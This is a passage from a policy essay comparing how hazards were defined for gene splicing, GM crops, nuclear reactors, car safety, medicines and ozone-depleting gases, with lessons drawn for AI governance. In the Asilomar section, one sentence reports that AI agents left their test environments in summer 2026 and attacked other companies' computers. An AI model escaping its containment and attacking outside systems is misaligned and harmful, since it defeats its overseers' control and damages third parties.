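Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected the idea that scientists should settle the matter. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also created a review board of residents. Cambridge Day reports that its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and that none had experience in biological research.

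The council asked the board whether experiments at the third of the NIH's four containment levels might harm public health in the city. Residents were now the judges, but their question was still close to the one the scientists had asked, without weapons or the engineering of humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25 and agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under slightly stricter rules. In February 1977 the council adopted the rules by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several things to the federal guidelines:

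- It covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, and banned those that needed more than the third level of containment.
- Laboratories had to try to check whether the bacteria had survived in their workers, and to report any unusual illness.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community with no ties to the institution.
- A city committee could visit laboratories and take reports of violations from staff.
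- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.
- If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city committee had to approve it.

Most of these additions concern who checks the work. The Asilomar scientists had largely left that checking to institutions and funders. A full year of fines came to only $73,000, so the power to close a laboratory mattered more. Under the last rule, a federal decision that an experiment was safer than first thought was no longer final in Cambridge, which gave the city a say in revising the definition.

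The board's verdict is good evidence that people without scientific training can handle a technical question if they have enough time. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but the existing data also supported them, so the board's agreement with them doesn't show that it merely deferred to experts.

Commercial use became an issue again within four years. McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, reports that the council revived the board, dormant since 1977, to study manufacturing. The council extended the rules to private industry the next year. In The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, Councillor Sandra Graham argues that industry could not be left to regulate itself. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) retains the oversight committee as the Cambridge Biosafety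 Committee. The city also became a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT probably explain much of that, but inspections and a lay board evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### Judging the plant or the method

Laboratories can contain a modified bacterium, but farmers have to plant crops outdoors, so regulators needed a definition of risk that didn't depend on escape. In 1986 the US government chose to judge GM crops by the product, leaving them to existing agencies under existing laws, on the view that a plant's traits matter more than how a breeder produced them. Europe based its rules on the process. From 1990 any plant made by genetic modification needed authorisation, and its developer had to supply evidence of safety.

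Suppose two breeders change the same letter of a wheat plant's DNA. One irradiates thousands of seeds and picks out a mutant with the change, while the other uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If the resulting plants are identical, so are their risks, and the product approach treats them alike. Under the European approach, only the second breeder needed authorisation, because the law exempted irradiation. One advantage of judging the process is that officials know how a company made a plant long before they know everything the plant does. American regulators didn't entirely follow the product approach, since the Department of Agriculture based its rules partly on whether a developer had used DNA from plant pests.

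In the late 1990s the EU effectively stopped approving GM products, although its law provided for approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the WTO (2006), its panel found that the EU had a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had categorically denied. The panel also found undue delays for 24 products and too little scientific evidence for several national bans, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

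The ruling settled less than either side wanted. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the EU had defended a right to allow GM products only after carefully assessing their risks. The panel objected to the delay but did not reject that right. Inside U.S. Trade reported that the panel also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious danger before science has proved it. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004 with a type of sweet maize. A trade panel could order faster decisions but could not create demand, and GM food stayed rare in European shops.

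Gene editing made the definition by process much harder to apply. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that plants produced by newer mutation methods fell under the GM law. But the European Parliament and Council accept in their *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) that no laboratory test can distinguish some edited plants from natural mutants. An inspector who finds such a plant can't tell from its DNA whether the law was broken.

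The regulation, adopted on 17 June 2026, creates two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also occur in nature or through ordinary breeding, and they are exempt from the GM rules once a check confirms that they qualify. The criteria limit the size and number of changes, and Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) gives the main limits as 20 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) and three sites in a protein-coding sequence. All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. According to the European Commission, the old rules remain in force until the new ones apply in July 2028.

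EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes this as a shift towards judging plants by their genes instead of by how breeders made them. The shift is only partial. An edited plant that tolerates a herbicide can't be in category 1, however small the change to its DNA, because careless use of such crops can produce resistant weeds and more spraying. The lawmakers concede that this happens "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance doesn't need authorisation under the GM rules. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, also point out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route to market.

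Much of the debate was about ownership and choice, which a safety assessment doesn't cover. Verfassungsblog calls patents the most hotly debated issue in the legislative process. In 2024 a citizens' jury on gene editing, convened by researchers at the University of Bayreuth, wanted no patents on edited plants and a separate listing for them on food labels. The law instead allows patents, with monitoring and a code of conduct, and requires labels for category 1 plants only on seeds. Greens/EFA's *From lab to fork without anyone’s knowledge* (2026) objects that patents will give a few multinationals more power over food. ENSSER's *EU, stop fooling yourself* (2026), from a network of critical scientists, rejects the idea that edited plants can count as equivalent to conventional ones at all. Verfassungsblog expects that opponents may challenge the law, so the settlement may not be final.

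### A probability for a reactor accident

Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation, AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. But until the late 1960s, engineers lacked the data and methods to prove it. The AEC did have an updated study of the damage an accident could do, but it published the study only after someone leaked it to the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1973, according to the group's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*.

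Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency, so that the agency licensing reactors would not also promote them. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and an unfinished project to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. It published the results in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

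Norman Rasmussen of MIT, who led the study, traced chains of failures and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two cooling systems fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in ten million years. But a fire could burn the cables of both systems and disable them together. If such a shared cause disables both one time in 1,000, the accident becomes about 11 times as likely. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have thought of shared causes such as the fire.

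Even a senior AEC official had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, which quotes him, lists unsound comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review among the faults critics found. The anti-nuclear group WISE International objects that Rasmussen's team analysed two reactor designs and applied the results to nearly 100 reactors, assuming that builders had followed the plans exactly and that parts didn't weaken with age.

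The summary for the public also measured risk in a way that favoured nuclear power. It put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. But the reactor figure counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer, which would make up most of the deaths in many accidents. The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979.

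Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident damaged confidence in the study's numbers but improved the reputation of its method. Rasmussen's team had estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so by that estimate the chance of a melt by then was only about 2.5 per cent. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but it made the figure look optimistic. However, the team had also warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that preoccupied regulators, and the accident involved both a small leak and human error.

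President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, five years after Congress had separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it. The NRC then demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and began to use probabilities more widely in regulation. In 1986 it set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's risk of dying in other accidents, or about one in two million a year. A neighbour can believe that a reactor meets this goal and still object to the nuclear waste, or to having had no say in where the reactor went.

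### Which questions came back

| | Gene splicing | GM crops in the EU | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | Molecular biologists, then the NIH | EU lawmakers | The AEC, then the NRC |
| In what unit? | Level of containment | Breeding method, and from 2028 also the size and number of genetic changes | Compliance with design rules, later also the probability of accidents |
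| Who had to prove what? | Researchers had to contain organisms that nobody had shown to be dangerous | Developers had to show safety | Operators had to show that a plant met the rules |
| Who could revise it? | The NIH, and Cambridge for its own laboratories | EU lawmakers, and now the Commission for some limits | The regulator, and Congress |
| What did it leave out? | Weapons, human engineering and commerce | Patents and who benefits | Waste and local consent |

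Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar did the most to prevent disputes among the scientists, partly because another body of law already dealt with them. An international ban on biological weapons took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference. The scientists' agreement did not make gene splicing safe, however. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban and used the technique in its weapons programme, which a conference on laboratory rules could hardly have prevented.

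The engineering of humans stayed off the agenda for decades because nobody could do it well. When CRISPR made it practical, Berg helped to organise another meeting in 2015, and three years later a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Commercial use returned to the agenda much sooner because companies wanted to build factories. Questions seem to have returned when people outside the laboratory could influence a practical decision, such as whether to allow a factory or buy a food. Three famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an expert settlement is most secure while only experts control the technology.

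The power to revise a definition also mattered. Asilomar and the EU both started with strict rules and expected to relax them. In 1992, according to Verfassungsblog, a European consumers' organisation accepted that some GM products might need only a quicker procedure once regulators had gained experience. The NIH could amend its own guidelines and soon did, whereas the EU needed agreement among governments and parliamentarians and took until 2026. But an agency that can relax a rule easily can also do it under pressure, and Cambridge guarded against that by requiring a second approval.

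### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where they produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the institute for using the meeting to promote longtermism, shut out the public and strengthen industry's control of the rules. They think the original Asilomar conference on gene splicing also gave technical experts too much power over what was debated, but they consider the AI meeting worse. The biologists discussed laboratory hazards they understood, while the AI participants focused on speculative dangers. The biologists also worked mainly with public money, whereas the AI meeting included people who stood to profit.

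The contrast over speculation is weaker than it looks. Grace shows that scientists in the 1970s also called the dangers of gene splicing speculative and complained about the lack of evidence. She also shows that they probably didn't have all the expertise needed to judge those dangers. The conflict of interest is a much better objection. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for this kind of self-government. Some of the biologists soon had commercial interests too. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, later received the first biotechnology patent, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. But the NIH, which had nothing to sell, paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. No public funder has similar power over the leading AI companies. This difference may help explain why biologists kept to their moratorium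 while the 2023 call for a pause in AI research failed.

Berg argued that Asilomar succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) thinks the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous. Matching containment to danger would have been useful in summer 2026, when AI agents left their test environments and attacked other companies' computers. Anthropic had already loosely based the levels in its safety policy on those for handling dangerous germs.

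Containment no longer works once a company releases a model. Like a crop, a commercial model is useful only outside the laboratory, where employers, patients and criminals whom its developers know little about use it. The scientists at Asilomar could postpone questions about use outside the laboratory because gene splicing had no products yet, but AI already has more than a billion users.

The essay in Issues in Science and Technology concludes from its historical cases that self-policing by experts is never enough. It describes Asilomar as a small part of a longer process that also involved the NIH, city councils and local residents. A defender of the Asilomar model can accept that and still want specialists to write the technical rules. The EU similarly asked independent experts to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but only after elected lawmakers had decided which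 duties the code would cover.

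## Definitions that gave regulators lasting power: cars, medicines and the ozone layer

The 1966 American law on vehicle safety, the American system for approving medicines, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, have all lasted for decades. Each divided the work between lawmakers and specialists, much as the EU did for its AI code of practice. There is enough evidence on each to examine how much of its success came from the definition.

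### Cars: from the driver to the vehicle

For decades American officials and carmakers mostly blamed road deaths on bad drivers. They responded with driving lessons, policing and better roads, and left car design to the manufacturers.

William Haddon, a doctor at New York State's health department, studied crashes the way other doctors studied epidemics. A crash injures people by passing on more energy than their bodies can withstand, so a better car can prevent an injury even when the driver makes a mistake. Haddon later arranged the causes of injury in a grid, which the table applies to a drunk driver who hits a tree at night.

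| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Drinking | Brakes | Street lighting |
| During the crash | Whether the driver wears a belt | Whether the steering column gives way | A tree close to the road |
| After the crash | Age and health | Whether the fuel tank leaks | Distance to a hospital |

An official who thinks the hazard is the bad driver will look mainly at the top left box.

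Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, took the argument to the public in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He attacked carmakers for ignoring the "second collision", in which people hit the inside of the car. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year.

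The Act defined vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk of accidents due to a vehicle's design, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. The second part gave the government authority over the inside of the car. A new federal agency, with Haddon as its first head, set standards for new cars from 1968. Most of these standards specify how a car must perform in a test and leave the design to the maker. For example, the steering column may move no more than five inches towards the driver in a 30-mile-an-hour crash.

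Carmakers certify their own cars, so they don't need permission to sell a new model. The regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), must justify each safety standard as practicable and objective. In 1972 a court blocked a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The duty to give reasons also made the standards harder to remove. The Reagan administration scrapped a later version of the rule in 1981, but the Supreme Court later held that the agency had not justified the decision.

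### What the vehicle standards achieved

Deaths per mile have fallen greatly, but this is weak evidence for the law. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles in 1923. The rate was about 5.5 in 1966, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts it at 1.10 in 2025. It fell by an average of 2.8 per cent a year before the law and 2.7 per cent a year after it. The two organisations count deaths slightly differently, but not by enough to affect this comparison. The rate had been rising for five years when Congress acted, which is a point in the law's favour, but it might have resumed its fall anyway.

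Better evidence comes from comparing cars with and without particular equipment. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane gives the example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Three-point belts would have cut the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510, and airbags would have cut that by 25.3 per cent, to 381. Each percentage applies only to the deaths that the earlier equipment didn't prevent, so adding the three would exaggerate the benefit.

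Kahane runs this calculation backwards from actual deaths and estimates that safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. About 34,000 people died on American roads that year. Without the technology, about 61,000 would have died, a rate of 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.1. Even that rate is far below the earlier 5.5, because of better roads, better medical care, less drunk driving and other changes.

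The estimate counts lives saved by the equipment, and only some of these can be credited to the law. It includes improvements that carmakers made voluntarily or before a standard required them. Seat belts, which work only when worn, saved 15,485 of the 27,621 people. The number of lives saved grew fastest when states began to require belt use, rising from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988.

Federal vehicle policy had encouraged those state laws. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, restored the requirement for airbags or automatic belts but offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Carmakers then lobbied for belt laws, but too few states passed ones that met her conditions, so the requirement survived. Haddon and Nader were right to look beyond the driver, but the law saved the most lives when it dealt with both the driver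 and the car.

### Peltzman's objection

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives on balance. He used trends from before 1966 to predict how many people would have died without the law, and found that actual deaths were no lower. In his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more crashes. He suggested that drivers who felt safer might drive faster or pay less attention.

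Kahane's total doesn't refute this, because his method starts from crashes that happened. If a belt made a driver careless, and the driver then crashed and survived, the method would count a life saved.

However, the later improvements were so large that a complete offset is hard to believe. By Kahane's estimate, occupants of the average vehicle in 2012 had a 56 per cent lower risk of death than those in the average vehicle of 1955, for the same driver on the same roads. To cancel that, more reckless driving would have had to multiply the risk by about 2.3 (1/0.44). Pedestrian deaths, which should have risen if Peltzman was right, fell by about 45 per cent between 1975 and 2009.

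Studies of driving behaviour find a smaller effect than Peltzman did, or none. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants, with no significant increase in deaths among other people. A later study of NASCAR races found that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but total injuries still fell. Some drivers do seem to respond to safety equipment, as Peltzman argued, but apparently not enough to wipe out the benefit.

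Pedestrian deaths show a gap in the definition, though. They rose steeply after 2009 and by 2022 were back at their 1975 level. Researchers suspect several causes, including larger vehicles. American crash standards had concentrated on people inside the car, and the US still had no standard for protecting pedestrians' heads when NHTSA proposed one in 2024.

### Medicines: from the label to the trial

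The first federal medicines law, in 1906, dealt mainly with adulterated products and false labels, so an honestly labelled poison could stay on sale. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes a private council, set up by the American Medical Association in 1905, that gave a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective. Companies could still sell medicines without the seal.

In 1937 a company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of the remaining bottles, but it could seize them only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bottle labelled "solution" would have been lawful. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could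 then sell the drug if the agency didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days.

The 1962 law reversed that default by making companies wait for the FDA's approval, and it also required them to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. Thalidomide doesn't explain why Congress added the effectiveness requirement, though it is the usual explanation for the law. The sedative caused severe birth defects in Europe, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States under the safety law that already existed.

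Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later proposed disaster exercises for AI, gives more credit to the FDA and its allies. According to a summary of his account in an Asterisk essay by a former FDA employee, the agency had helped to draft a reform bill that was failing in Congress. Staff of the Senate subcommittee behind the bill leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which published it in July 1962. Congress passed the law in October. The scandal gave the FDA an opportunity to put into law a definition it already had.

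### The power to say what "effective" means

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) traces the FDA's influence to its veto over new drugs. Most regulators can fine a company or order a recall once a product is on sale, but very few can keep the product off the market. A drug company that needs FDA approval will attend closely to what the agency's officials want, even when no rule requires it.

According to *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Carpenter divides the agency's power into three kinds. Directive power lets it give orders, such as telling a company to recall a product. Gatekeeping power is its veto. Conceptual power lets it shape the terms that everyone in the field uses, including "safe", "effective" and the phases of a trial.

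Regulations that followed the 1962 law divided human testing into three phases. In phase 1, a few people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase 3 they test it on a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers ran trials before the law, but companies now plan budgets and hire staff around these phases, and investors value a drug by the phase it has reached.

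The word "effective" needed more interpretation. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two successful trials. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to help in a single trial, so the chance of this happening twice in a row is about 1 in 1,600. But a company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would have about a 1 in 40 chance of getting at least two good results, and could show the FDA only those. Requiring two successful trials is therefore a strong test only if the regulator knows about all the other trials. Registering trials in advance solves much of the problem, and Asterisk credits the FDA with making that practice common.

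The best evidence that the new definition mattered comes from the FDA's review of older drugs, which it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found that 1,051 of them, or 31 per cent, failed the new definition because they were ineffective.

AI companies' safety frameworks currently give them much of the conceptual power in their own field.

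### Patients who die waiting

Meeting a strict definition of "effective" takes time, and Carpenter himself acknowledges that some patients may suffer or die while they wait for a drug that would have helped them. Peltzman made this argument too, and in 1973 he estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them better on average. Other critics complained of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europeans before Americans. *Fostering Resilience in the Medical Marketplace* (Gulfo and Briggeman, 2018) argues that the FDA now demands far more than evidence of safety and effectiveness, and that this has raised development times, costs and prices.

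Delaying drugs for more testing prevents more deaths than it causes only if enough of the drugs turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a drug would save 5,000 people a year if it works, but would kill 20,000 before anyone noticed if it is dangerous. An extra year of trials that reliably showed which was true would save lives on balance only if the chance that the drug was dangerous was above one in five. For a fatal cancer with no other treatment, the threshold would be much higher, because patients have less to lose. A single standard for every disease would be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

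The FDA has moved in that direction under pressure from patients. People with AIDS or cancer demanded faster access to drugs in the 1980s, and the agency let some of them use experimental drugs and accepted earlier signs of benefit in place of evidence on survival. From 1992, companies paid fees that funded more reviewers. According to Asterisk, the drug lag is gone and the FDA has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world.

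This answers the complaint about slow reviews much better than the one about expensive trials. A standard review lasts about a year, but the trials before it usually take several, so hiring more reviewers can't remove most of the wait. Carpenter also led a study that linked the FDA's rush to meet review deadlines with later safety problems, a finding the agency disputed. In 2004 critics blamed the FDA for acting too slowly on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx, already on sale, caused heart attacks and strokes.

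The legal definition has lasted, but the FDA's authority rests partly on its reputation, which is more fragile. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job on drugs fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006. Asterisk reports that under the second Trump administration the agency has lost an estimated 15 per cent of its staff to cuts, and that political appointees have overruled its scientists. The words "safe and effective" will still be in the statute, but how well they protect patients depends on the people who interpret them.

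### Ozone: one unit for many gases

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and destroy the ozone. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, the prediction led some governments and many consumers to give up CFC spray cans by 1980, five years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

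Dozens of gases damage ozone, some far more than others, so the Montreal Protocol limits them by ozone depletion potential rather than by total weight. This is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys, so CFC-11 scores 1. As UNEP's *Article 3* sets out, each country multiplies its production of each gas by the gas's potential and adds up the results within each group of gases. It does the same for imports and exports.

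Take two gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners, CFC-12 and its partial substitute HCFC-22:

| Gas | Production | Ozone depletion potential | Weighted production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1,000 tonnes | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| HCFC-22 | 1,000 tonnes | 0.055 | 55 |

A factory would have to make about 18,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 to do as much damage as 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12. The unit also gave companies some choice. A country with an allowance of 1,000 units could make 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 or 1,250 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113, which scores 0.8, and could cut whichever was cheaper to replace. It couldn't offset CFCs against halons, which are used to fight fires, because halons belong to a separate group with its own limit.

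Scientists' estimates of these potentials change, but UNEP OzonAction (2016) stresses that the treaty uses fixed values for reporting. A country therefore can't breach its limit just because someone publishes a better measurement. Governments can vote to update a value, and in 1995 they cut the figure for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

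OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would also reduce many different systems to one number. But perplexity is only a proxy for danger, and nobody has a direct estimate of harm for AI models comparable to ozone depletion potential.

### Tightening the limits

The original treaty, as published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), only required producers to cut five CFCs to half their 1986 level. The treaty's main strength was its procedure for changing that figure.

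At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of alternatives. Governments can then adjust the limits. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires them to seek consensus, but allows a vote if they fail. An adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. It then binds every party, even those that voted against it, usually six months after official notice.

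Governments used the procedure quickly. In June 1990 they agreed to end production of the five CFCs in richer countries by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives March 1991 as the date this change took effect. In 1992 governments brought the deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new gas to the treaty is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment agreed at the same 1990 meeting didn't take effect until August 1992.

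Other rules gave countries reasons to join. Members had to ban imports of the controlled gases, and later of some products containing them, from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and money towards the cost. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

### Why the industry accepted it

CFC makers at first responded much as the lead industry had. In the 1970s DuPont, the largest producer, asked for proof of harm and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Three things had changed by the late 1980s.

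The evidence had become much stronger. In March 1988, soon after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. American companies also had commercial reasons to want a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while many European competitors kept selling them, and American companies feared that Congress or the courts would impose further limits on them alone.

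The third change was the development of substitutes, which made regulation possible but also depended on it. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s, wound down the search around 1981, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed it once they seemed likely again. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. A treaty created the market, and large chemical companies were well placed to supply it. CFCs also made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so they were much easier for the company to give up than cigarettes were for Philip Morris.

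Some CFC substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and score zero for ozone depletion, so the unit that helped to end CFCs gave companies no reason to avoid them. But the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes HFCs as very powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs according to how much they warm the climate. Governments could correct this side effect of the treaty because they already had the experts, the reporting system and the annual meetings.

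### Results in the atmosphere

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

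The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because unusually strong winds circling Antarctica kept the air cold. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, quotes an estimate that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their 2000 levels. The hole's average area was 25 million square kilometres, so the treaty made it up to about 12 per cent smaller.

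That comparison understates the benefit, since emissions would have kept growing after 2000 without the treaty. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The figure depends on the assumed growth, and some countries would surely have acted alone, but even a smaller loss would have been serious damage that the treaty prevented.

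The treaty's definition of "production" excludes gas that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, and this exclusion now threatens part of the gain. Negotiators expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5 per cent of the gas to leak. Down To Earth describes an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent leaks. With 2.63 times the use and 7.2 times the leak rate, leakage is about 19 times what officials in 2000 would have calculated. The study estimates that this could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The quick procedure can change limits and ozone values but not the meaning of "production", so closing the gap completely would probably take an amendment.

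### What the three settlements share

| | Cars | Medicines | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | Injury researchers and campaigners, then Congress | The FDA and its allies in Congress | Governments, advised by scientists |
| In what unit? | Performance in a set test | Results of controlled trials | Tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential |
| Who had to prove what? | The agency had to justify each standard, and makers had to meet it | Companies had to show safety and effectiveness | Countries had to show that they kept to their limits |
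| Who could revise it? | The agency, subject to the courts and Congress | The FDA for most details, and Congress | Member governments, by vote if necessary |
| What did it leave out? | Pedestrians, for the most part | Patients harmed by delay | Climate effects until 2016, and feedstock |

All three definitions attach the risk to something officials can examine before it hurts anyone. They can crash-test a car, read the results of a drug trial or count tonnes of gas, but they can't predict which driver will make a mistake next week. Each arrangement also let specialists or governments change the technical details without a new law, while a legislature or treaty kept the purpose fixed. European law on GM crops had no comparable way to adapt to gene editing.

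Regulation also left these industries with products to sell. Carmakers could sell cars with seat belts, drug companies could sell the drugs that passed, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Cigarette makers had no safe cigarette to offer, which helped keep their product outside the FDA's power. A law requiring AI models to pass safety tests would resemble the successful cases if developers can build useful models that pass. But nobody yet knows how to build a model that would reliably stay under human control, or how to confirm by testing that it would.

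The cases differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Drug companies have to prove their products safe, whereas NHTSA has to justify its own standards. The car law still saved a great many lives, probably in part because evidence about cars is quick and fairly cheap to get. A crash test takes a fraction of a second, and tens of thousands of real crashes a year show whether the result holds on the road. A burden like NHTSA's is much harder to meet when harm takes decades to appear and the manufacturer holds most of the data, as American regulators found with industrial chemicals.

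## Definitions that left regulators weak: chemicals, benzene and bank size

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 industrial chemicals stay on the American market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that it presented an "unreasonable risk". In 1980 the Supreme Court placed a similar burden on the workplace safety regulator in a case about benzene. The test for banks was simpler because it was based on their size, but Congress raised the size threshold in 2018, so fewer banks automatically faced stricter rules. The regulators kept most of their formal powers, but the definitions made those powers harder to use.

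| | Chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Workplace chemicals, from 1980 | Banks, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | Congress, then an appeals court | Congress, then the Supreme Court | Congress and the Federal Reserve |
| In what unit? | Cost per life saved, product by product | Chance of illness or death over a working life | Total assets |
| Who had to prove what? | The EPA had to show unreasonable risk, and that no milder rule would do | The regulator had to show a significant risk from each substance | The Federal Reserve had to justify stricter rules below the line |
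| Who could revise it? | Congress | Congress or the Supreme Court | Congress, and the Federal Reserve for banks above $100 billion |

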